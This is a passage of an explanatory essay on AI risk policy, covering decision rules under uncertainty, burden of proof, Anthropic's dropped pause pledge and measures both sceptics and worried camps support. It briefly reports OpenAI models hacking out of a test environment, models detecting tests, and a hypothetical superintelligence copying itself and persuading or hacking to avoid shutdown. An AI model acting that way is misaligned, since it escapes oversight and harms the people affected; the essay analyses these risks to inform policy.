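The distraction argument also has an international form, which holds that people in rich countries decide which dangers the world should worry about, while people elsewhere suffer more from the harms that are overlooked. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) warn that powerful states' focus on technical safety could leave AI's social and economic effects, to which Africa is more vulnerable, neglected in global rules.

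Iluobe and Selvan (2026) report in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Safety tests designed elsewhere don't work reliably in African conditions, partly because of the continent's many languages. Yet harm has already occurred there, as when doctored audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections.

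Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union, to see what African governments focused on. Every strategy heavily emphasised economic development. The dangers governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Allaham and colleagues found a similar pattern in news coverage, where existential risks had a smaller share in Africa than in any other region.

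Iluobe and Selvan argue that African governments should pay more attention to long-term AI risks, such as AI power concentrated in a few companies, weaker democratic oversight and advanced systems with harmful goals. In their view, a few countries are now writing rules that will be hard to change later, and governments that treat safety as a luxury will have to live with the result. They thank people at an effective altruism conference for inspiring some of their thinking, so their advice may partly reflect that movement's priorities.

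Still, the objection shows that Africans have too little say, not that the extreme risk matters less to them. Extinction would kill people in Nairobi as surely as people in San Francisco. The strategies also suggest that the hope of getting rich from AI is the main thing drawing ministers' attention away from both present harms and extreme risk.

### Problems that belong to both sides

Some measures address both extreme risks and present harms. Ball and Coxon draw opposite lessons from the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI could have prevented it by sealing the test environment properly and having someone watch it. Those precautions would satisfy both people who fear a superintelligence escaping and people who want companies to stop breaking into other people's computers.

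Roytburg and Miller find similar overlaps in research. Ethics researchers want companies to be able to explain why a system refused someone a loan, and safety researchers want to look inside a model to see whether it is deceiving them. Both need ways to find out how an opaque system reaches its decisions. Some campaigners already work together in groups such as the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations.

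The overlap is limited because some measures address only present harms, such as paying artists whose work companies used for training, and others address only extreme risk, such as a treaty on superintelligence.

### Could smaller harms add up to an existential one?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate present harms from extreme risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the second, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

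Her example is set in 2040 and doesn't involve superintelligence. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Criminals exploit insecure household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments riot. Countries are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into war.

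The argument matters for priorities because it could make work on present harms a way to prevent extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of such a cyberattack. If a healthy society would have a one-in-1,000 chance of collapsing permanently afterwards and a weakened one a 5% chance, the risk of permanent collapse is

*0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01%* for the healthy society and *0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%* for the weakened one.

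Keeping society healthy would then remove 98% of this particular risk, even if nobody managed to make the cyberattack less likely.

However, the result depends on the chance of permanent collapse, which nobody knows. Civilisations have fallen before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than earlier ones, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered, so Covid-19 is better evidence that shocks spread than that their effects are permanent. Her scenario is more plausible as a catastrophic risk than as an existential one, and she allows for this weaker reading.

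A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the real world is this complex, and that this is a reason to start monitoring. She proposes central control over the most advanced AI and a network of regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for signs of a wider crisis. She leaves open how they would recognise a dangerous threshold before society crossed it.

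Even if she is right, her argument doesn't cover every present harm. Biased tenant-screening software can lead a landlord to refuse someone a home without making civilisation any more fragile. A regulator who cared about present harms only as steps towards a collapse would have no reason to fix the software.

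## How can one decide without an agreed probability?

A committee that has to choose between fixing biased software and preparing for superintelligence can't wait for experts to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Since 1981, American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of every significant regulation. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that this method works well only if officials can put fairly reliable probabilities on the harms. When they can't, decision theorists have proposed several other rules but haven't agreed on one.

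### One table, several rules

Suppose a suspected danger, if real, would cause a loss of $1,000 billion, and a government can prevent all of it by spending $10 billion.

| | The danger is real | The danger isn't real |
|---|---|---|
| Take the measure | −10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 |

The choice is easy if everyone agrees on the probability. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 1,000 times the probability that the danger is real, so the measure is worth its cost if that probability is above 1%, the measure's break-even probability. Two people who put the probability at 2% and 50% can both support the measure, but someone who puts it at 0.1% can't.

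Maximin is a rule for choosing without a probability. It means taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcome is −10 with the measure and −1,000 without it, so the government takes the measure.

Under another rule, minimax regret, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between an outcome and the best one the government could have achieved in the same circumstances. The measure has a regret of 10 if there is no danger, while doing nothing has a regret of 990 if there is, so the government again chooses the measure.

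The two rules disagree when the measure is expensive. If it costs 600, a government that follows maximin takes it, because the worst outcome is losing 600 rather than 1,000. A government that follows minimax regret does nothing, because the measure could waste 600, whereas doing nothing could turn out at most 400 worse than acting.

A government can also work with a range of probabilities, such as 0.1% to 10%. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of between 1 and 100, so a measure that costs 10 is better at some probabilities in the range and worse at others. Under the maximality rule that Mogensen considers plausible, the government may choose either option. A cautious government could give extra weight to the bad end of the range. If it puts 60% of the weight on the loss of 100 and 40% on the loss of 1, doing nothing counts as a loss of

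*0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 60.4,*

so it takes the measure. However, no evidence can show that 60% is the right weight, and a government that gave the bad end less than about 9% would do nothing.

The rules differ enormously in how much they would let the government spend.

| Rule | Take the measure if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 1,000 |
| Minimax regret | 500 |
| Range of 0.1% to 10%, with 60% of the weight on the bad end | 60.4 |
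| Range of 0.1% to 10%, if the measure must be better at every probability | 1 |

Maximin and minimax regret don't mention probabilities, but they still imply them. In this example, a government that follows maximin acts as if the danger were certain, and one that follows minimax regret acts as if it had a 50% chance. A government that knew nothing about either possibility might also assume a 50% chance, and would then make the same choice as one following minimax regret. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) calls that assumption arbitrary, since someone who knows nothing has no reason to think the chances are equal.

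Minimax regret has a stranger fault. Adding an option that the government rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the measure costs 600, so the government does nothing. Then someone proposes banning the technology, which would lose 100 if the technology is dangerous and 900 if it would have been safe and useful. The government rejects the ban because its maximum regret is 900. But if the danger is real, the ban is now the best option, and doing nothing is 900 worse than it, up from 400. The measure's maximum regret is still 600, which is now the smallest, so the government takes the measure.

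### When every option can end in catastrophe

The example so far assumes that the measure removes the danger completely, which no AI policy is certain to do. Suppose instead that it costs 10 and works only half the time. In the worst case, the government pays the 10 and still loses the 1,000, for a total of 1,010. The worst outcome of doing nothing is a loss of 1,000, so a government that follows maximin does nothing, even if the danger is almost certain and the measure would halve it.

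If the catastrophe is human extinction, also losing the 10 makes the outcome no worse, because nobody will be left to miss it. Every option's worst outcome is then equally bad, so maximin gives no guidance. Phillips-Robins makes this point about an official who wants to rule out the worst possible pandemic. Every policy leaves some chance of it, so the official still has to decide which precautions to take and how much to spend on them.

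Minimax regret handles this case better. The government's maximum regret would be the wasted 10 if it adopted the measure and 990 if it did nothing.

Phillips-Robins also points out that both acting and not acting can carry catastrophic risks. Research on dangerous viruses might prevent the next pandemic or cause it, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. He concludes that officials should estimate probabilities as well as they can, because their decisions implicitly rely on such estimates anyway. For example, people who refuse to put a number on the risk of a terrorist attack on the New York subway still ride the subway to work, which they wouldn't do if they thought an attack was likely.

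Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities for cars, strangers and mysterious noises from the choices his two Labradors make. That doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. An observer can infer a probability from almost any choice, but that probability may be a poor basis for the next choice.

Both are partly right. A government that rejects a measure with a break-even probability of 1% is acting as if the danger were less likely than that, and citizens can fairly ask why. But officials only have to defend the view that the probability is below 1%, without giving an exact estimate.

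### When is the worst case enough?

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson recommends maximin for AI. He argues that governments already regulate dangers they can't measure precisely, such as climate change and pandemics, and that waiting for exact figures could delay restrictions on AI until it is too late. He also says most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Whether that holds depends on how surveys word the question, since the median answer to the best-known version was 5%.

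Tokson's example of a good first step was SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Even if such a law worked well, some chance of extinction would remain, so by strict maximin it would be no better than having no law. The real argument for the bill was that it might reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and legislators needed at least a rough idea of by how much to weigh that against the cost.

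In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to leave people worse off. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, he thinks it can make sense in special circumstances, such as when nobody knows the probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains they would give up, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two options. Option A will either pay someone $100 or get them shot. Option B will either pay them $50 or get them slapped on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, most people would happily choose B and give up the chance of an extra $50.

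A ban on advanced AI is different because people would give up a lot. Sunstein expects that removing AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Maximin can also exhaust a budget. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards that have up to a 90% chance of happening. Under maximin, it could spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the hazards that will probably occur. This is a serious problem for using maximin to set priorities, since AI isn't the only technology with a terrible worst case.

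Gardiner would apply the rule only to realistic threats, which would shorten the list. But as Phillips-Robins points out, deciding which threats are realistic means estimating probabilities again.

Officials can sometimes decide without probabilities by comparing the possible gains and losses. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it whatever the probabilities are. If a technology could gain $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, they would be foolish to ban it, although maximin favours a ban. Neither example involves an existential risk. Sunstein thinks officials have to use judgement in the hardest cases, but he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples and accepts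 that this approach may lead to too many precautions.

### Who has to prove what?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This follows from the first table, where the break-even probability is the cost of the measure divided by the loss it prevents. If the measure costs 10, the break-even probability is 1% for a loss of 1,000 and 0.001% for a loss of a million.

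Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Thiokol's managers first agreed and recommended a delay. After a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, the managers overruled their engineers. The seals failed, and all seven people on board died.

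NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman thought it was about one in 100. Price argues that AI needs a much stricter limit, because it could kill eight billion people rather than a crew of seven. He suggests a crude upper limit of about one in 10 million, the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. It isn't obvious what would count as one flight for AI, but nearly every published estimate of the risk is far above that limit. He concludes that the burden of proof is on people who want to set the danger aside, and he criticises *Nature* for calling concerns about it "fearmongering" without the expertise to rule it out.

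The comparison has limits, some of which Price acknowledges. Boisjoly's team had designed the system they were worried about and could name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause it. NASA could also have waited for a warmer day, whereas a long delay to AI could greatly delay new medicines. The break-even probability depends on the cost of the precaution as well as the size of the disaster. If the measure in the table cost 500 instead of 10, that probability would rise from 1% to 50%.

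Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Tokson objects that this standard would rule out a great many existing laws. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) considers it sensible not to treat a lack of decisive evidence as a reason to refuse to regulate, but this leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts hospitals with courts. An emergency department admits many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Regulating AI resembles the hospital's problem from the viewpoint of people whom the technology might kill, and the court's from the viewpoint of a researcher who isn't allowed to publish a harmless model.

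It makes sense for the burden of proof to grow with what someone is asking for. Studying the danger costs little, so anyone who wants to stop studying it should have to show that it is negligible. Someone who wants to ban a technology should have to show much more than that harm is possible. Price mostly argues against people who dismiss the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue against people who want to restrict AI, so both could be right. They disagree most sharply about measures that are expensive now but would be useless later.

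Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, is closer to Price. He wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, because the stakes are high and nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as its developers intend. He would accept a later cure for cancer if the delay gave people more time to control the risks. He considers the median estimates from surveys of AI researchers an important signal, but not enough on their own to drive policy.

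A company that wants to build something potentially lethal should have to give reasons for thinking it is safe. But a demand for strong evidence could become a permanent ban if nobody says what evidence would be enough. Regulators who put the burden of proof on developers therefore need to specify which tests a system must pass and who will run them.

### Belief and plausibility

Experts usually describe the risk with one probability, which doesn't show how much evidence they have. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that they also report two technical quantities, belief and plausibility. Belief measures the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

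Suppose nobody has seen three sides of a six-sided die. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank. A third of the visible sides have a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling one is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the belief is 1/6. As many as four could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance about the three unseen sides.

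Evidence for a claim and evidence against it don't have to add up to 100%. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder, the jury has 80% belief that the accused is guilty but no belief that they are innocent, because an unreliable witness gives the jury no evidence either way.

An expert can therefore give three numbers that add up to one: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is

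*evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against).*

In the eight-week project described earlier, the worried participants began with a median estimate of 25%. Lohn shows that a 25% probability could represent very different states of knowledge.

| Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

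The first expert has plenty of evidence, and three-quarters of it points to safety. The second has almost no evidence and can't rule out a catastrophe. More research probably won't help the first expert much, but it could completely change the second one's mind.

The sceptics and the worried group could have reached 0.1% and 25% even if both put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.0005 and differed only in how much evidence against it they thought they had. Lohn doesn't think this happened, since the groups gave different arguments, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

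The method doesn't settle how to combine the views of experts who disagree. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are undecided about the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign those remainders to safety, the combined belief falls to 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

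The method also doesn't settle what to do. The second expert's belief of 0.1% is below the break-even probability of 1% in the first table, but the plausibility of 99.7% is far above it, so a government still has to decide how much weight to give each. It can't rely on plausibility alone, because any danger that nobody has studied has a plausibility of 100%, even if nobody has any reason to fear it. The three numbers are more useful for deciding whether to pay for research before acting.

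### Should a government wait for better evidence?

Waiting can be worthwhile if the evidence will arrive in time. Suppose the government in the first table can wait for a perfect signal of whether the danger is real. It will then pay for the measure only if the measure is needed. But the harm may strike before the signal arrives.

If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, and *h* is the chance that a real danger strikes first, the expected cost of waiting is

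*p × [h × 1,000 + (1 − h) × 10].*

Acting now costs 10. If the chance of danger is 2%, waiting is better unless *h* is above about 49%. If the chance is 20%, that threshold falls to about 4%.

| Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is better if the chance that harm strikes first is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% |

Two people can therefore agree that the measure is worth taking and disagree only about when. If the chance that harm strikes during the wait is 10%, someone who puts the danger at 2% should wait, while someone who puts the danger at 20% should act at once.

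Real warning signals are imperfect. A test that misses one real danger in ten is as bad as a 10% chance that the harm comes before any warning. That is enough to rule out waiting if the danger has a 20% chance of being real. AI tests could easily miss that many dangers, since models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

Governments also need time to respond. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, and sometimes decades. If a law takes three years to pass, a warning that comes one year before the harm is too late for the law to prevent it.

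The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared or act too late to prevent the harm.

The table doesn't solve the dilemma, because nobody knows *h* either. As Sunstein notes, an agency that lacks the information to decide usually also lacks the information to work out how harmful delay would be. But governments can reduce the chance that harm strikes first, for example by drafting emergency rules in advance and training people to enforce them. This makes waiting safer even if p(doom) stays the same.

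### Will there be a chance to step in?

Some people are comfortable waiting because they expect many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people can deal with a doomsday computer by not building one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive until the whole economy was automated, because it would need them to supply its energy and chips. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

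Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to intervene once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. Their argument assumes a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. People might still be able to stop a dangerous but less capable system, but only if someone noticed in time. In summer 2026, OpenAI took weeks to discover some of its models' hacks.

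Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about intervening before anyone builds a superintelligence, but this requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. Recognising it is hard because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and researchers still understand little about how models work. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, no leading company joined. They take this as a sign that companies won't act responsibly when even more is at stake. That may be too pessimistic, because a company that refuses to stop over a general worry might still stop after a clear warning.

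Having many checkpoints helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and people have a 50% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of failing at all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if competition or poor monitoring makes people fail at the first, it may make them fail at the others too. In the extreme case, failing at the first always means failing at the rest, so the probability of failing at all five is 50%.

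### Promises that depend on test results

People who disagree about the risk can agree in advance on what they will do if a test finds a particular danger. Suppose they promise to take the measure that costs 10 if a perfect test finds the danger. Someone who puts the danger at 2% expects the promise to cost 0.2 on average, and someone who puts it at 20% expects it to cost 2. Both can accept the promise, since the sceptic thinks it will probably never take effect.

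Anthropic made a promise like this in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the safeguards for a more capable model in place in time (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company said the industry hadn't reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced the automatic pause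 with more flexible responses, which a board member contrasted with tying the company to the mast.

The image comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. It worked because he couldn't untie himself. Anthropic, however, set its own thresholds and could rewrite the policy whenever keeping the promise became too burdensome. It had published three more versions by the end of May.

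Anthropic's argument about competition may still be right. In the earlier example of the AI company's managers, stopping alone was the safer choice only if the chance that a rival would carry on was below two-thirds. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and the promise to pause was valuable because it didn't depend on what rivals did. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless.

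That conclusion goes too far, because a voluntary promise can lead to a binding law, which a company can't rewrite as it can its own policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits company policies of this kind with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

OpenAI has proposed a different solution to the problem of pausing alone. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on the limits and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows.

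If every leading company kept to the same limits, none would fall behind by obeying them. But each company would need to know that the others were obeying, and the penalty for breaking the agreement would have to exceed what a company could gain by getting ahead. The forfeitable deposit that Tan suggests is one way to impose such a penalty.

The companies would also need a shared way to measure capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words.

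Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, gives a single figure that outsiders could check if companies let them test their models on the same text. However, it doesn't directly measure dangerous abilities such as hacking a power grid or deceiving a supervisor. A company could stay within the perplexity limit while using better tools and further training to make its models much more dangerous. Tests of specific abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, measure the danger more directly, but they can miss abilities that nobody thought to test for.

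The threshold must also be low enough to leave time for a response. If a company needs a year to build the safeguards and its models will become dangerous six months after they reach the threshold, the promise has to include a pause of at least six months, or the safeguards will come too late.

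## Which measures make sense whether the risk is large or small?

People who can't agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still agree that it is above a measure's break-even probability, the point at which the measure becomes worth its cost. Most measures remove only part of a danger, so the full sum is

*break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed).*

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $5 billion, it breaks even at

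*$5 billion ÷ ($100 trillion × 0.1) = 0.05%.*

Three people might put the risk at 0.1%, 3% and 25%. These are close to the estimates of the sceptics in the eight-week project, the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament and the worried group. They would expect the measure to prevent average losses of $10 billion, $300 billion and $2.5 trillion respectively. All three can support it without changing their minds about the risk.

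A measure that costs $1 trillion and removes the same tenth of the risk breaks even if the risk is 10%. Only the person who puts the risk at 25% should support it, and the other two are right to refuse, given their own estimates. To decide on this measure, the three have to settle their disagreement about the risk or take a vote.

The share of the risk a measure would remove is usually the number in this calculation with the least evidence behind it. An audit programme has a budget, and forecasters have argued about p(doom) for years, but hardly anyone has measured how much of the risk a given law would remove. If the $5 billion measure removes a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, its break-even probability rises from 0.05% to 5%, and two of its three supporters should no longer support it. If it increases the risk, no estimate of the danger is high enough to justify it.

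Many measures do some good even if no catastrophe ever occurs, and that benefit can be subtracted from their cost. If the $5 billion measure also prevents $4 billion in losses from ordinary cybercrime, the break-even probability falls to 0.01%. If it prevents more than $5 billion, it is worth buying even for someone who puts the risk at zero.

### Measures that pay for themselves

A robust measure has to help if the risk is high and also, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask, if it is negligible.

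Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that the two sides can easily compromise, because some defences against a superintelligence make ordinary misuse of AI worse, and some defences against misuse increase the risk from a superintelligence. They base their policy on resilience instead, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. A resilient society prepares for harm in advance to limit the damage.

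They describe most of their proposals as "no regret" policies. Some protect society in general, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets. Others, such as hiring technical experts and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more, give governments the knowledge to act. Still others deal directly with AI, through early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for software makers who want to use AI to find their own security flaws.

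These policies are fairly easy to justify if the risk is small, but their value varies widely if it is large. An early warning system could be very valuable to someone who expects AI to escape control, while a healthier free press would probably reduce that danger very little.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying experts to attack and then repair the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, which can't afford such help. To guard against engineered diseases, they suggest screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking who has access to dangerous substances. A supplier that checks its orders can stop a terrorist whether they learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

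Kapoor and Narayanan take encouragement from the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools to repair their own systems, and they had better access to those systems than attackers did. They admit that the early internet was much rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. A society can recover from a few years like that, so the example is weaker evidence about a danger that might not allow recovery.

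One set of their proposals fails the high-risk test, as they acknowledge. Publishing models openly, encouraging competition and dividing authority among several regulators would all help if AI remains a tool, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Suppose that promoting open models brings $20 billion in ordinary benefits but raises the risk of the $100 trillion catastrophe by a hundredth of its present size. The policy then does more harm than good if the risk is above

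*$20 billion ÷ ($100 trillion × 0.01) = 2%.*

The person at 0.1% should favour it, and the people at 3% and 25% should oppose it. Kapoor and Narayanan would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is possible for competition policy or the number of regulators, but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

### Paying to find out

In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments as well as researchers should work to reduce uncertainty. Very little research shows how criminals use AI, for example, and the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms, draws on news reports, so it reflects what journalists consider newsworthy. Kapoor and Narayanan want public money for such research, rules that make companies report failures, and more joint projects between researchers who disagree. They would also judge every AI policy partly by the evidence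 it produces. Open models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, but a company can more easily monitor how people use a model it keeps private.

By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had turned some of this into a research programme. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, because many forecasts of explosive progress depend on that ability. In the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Both sceptics and worried people can support such tests, sceptics in the hope of showing that the worry is exaggerated and worried people as a warning.

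The tests may not bring the two sides much closer together, since even the best questions in the eight-week project would have closed little of the gap. This kind of research is cheap enough to make sense whether the risk is large or small, but it would be unwise to put off every other decision until it produces agreement.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, funded the work. The report divides opinion into three camps: people who think AI is overhyped, those who think it is a powerful but manageable technology, and those who think it may become an independent power. It suggests asking, for any proposal, what evidence would count for or against the danger the proposal addresses, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to change course.

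The report calls for officials to be able to check claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies. This would be useful to all three camps. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype wants officials to catch false advertising before they buy a system that doesn't work. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology wants them to notice when a hospital trusts it too much, and someone who fears an AI takeover wants them to recognise a dangerous model. However, the report deliberately gives less attention to the view that AI is overhyped, so its full list of policies has been tested less rigorously against that view than against the other two.

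### What the opposed camps agreed

*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* both appeared in April 2025, and readers treated them as opposites. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. That July, people from both sides met for a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then helped them write down what they agreed on, and Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025.

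They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that it would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, and that it might still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight. They also agreed on six policy points. The table adds a reason to support each one at either end of the range of estimates.

| What both sides support | A reason if the risk is small | A reason if the risk is large |
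|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment, and treating every AI system as possibly misaligned | Unreliable products harm their users | A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone |
| Keeping today's AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, on its own | AI makes mistakes | It closes an easy route to power |
| Openness about safety measures, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Customers learn about defects | Outsiders learn about dangerous abilities |
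| Technical expertise in government | Officials buy and regulate AI more sensibly | Officials can recognise an emergency |
| Spreading useful AI through the economy | People get better services | Defenders learn to use it and discover its weaknesses |
| Watching for rapid, secret improvement of AI by AI | It costs little if nothing happens | It may be the only warning |

Most of these measures make sense whether the risk is large or small, but the case for spreading AI through the economy is the weakest if the risk is large. AI sales also pay for the race to build more powerful systems, and someone who puts the risk at 25% may think this outweighs what defenders learn from wider use. The authors say they don't mean "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

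The two sides still disagree about what would keep a very powerful AI safe. Kapoor and Narayanan think that other controls can provide much of the safety even if alignment remains imperfect. Kokotajlo's side expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also rejects the idea of labeling some risks speculative and then giving them lower priority. Both sides would fund alignment research, but they would probably set very different budgets for it.

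### Different reasons for the same policy

Lawyers call this kind of bargain an incompletely theorized agreement, a term Cass Sunstein introduced in the 1990s. The parties agree on what to do without having to agree on why. One example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different religions and philosophies could support without agreeing on where rights come from.

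In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed such agreements for AI policy. They recommend this approach when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the parties face an urgent practical problem. The dispute about p(doom) fits the first condition very well. Whether it fits the second depends on how urgent AI policy is. Stix and Maas judge it urgent but acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree.

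They give rules against mass manipulation as an example. Some campaigners want to stop companies from steering what people buy and believe today. Others fear that a future government could use the same tools to make its values permanent. Both groups can support a law that requires companies to disclose how their systems influence people. They could also cooperate on disinformation, military AI and when researchers should withhold work that others might misuse.

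A policy can attract supporters who aren't part of this dispute. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, presents resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national AI strategy. An official who mainly wants to win that competition could vote for the same power grid protections as someone who fears extinction.

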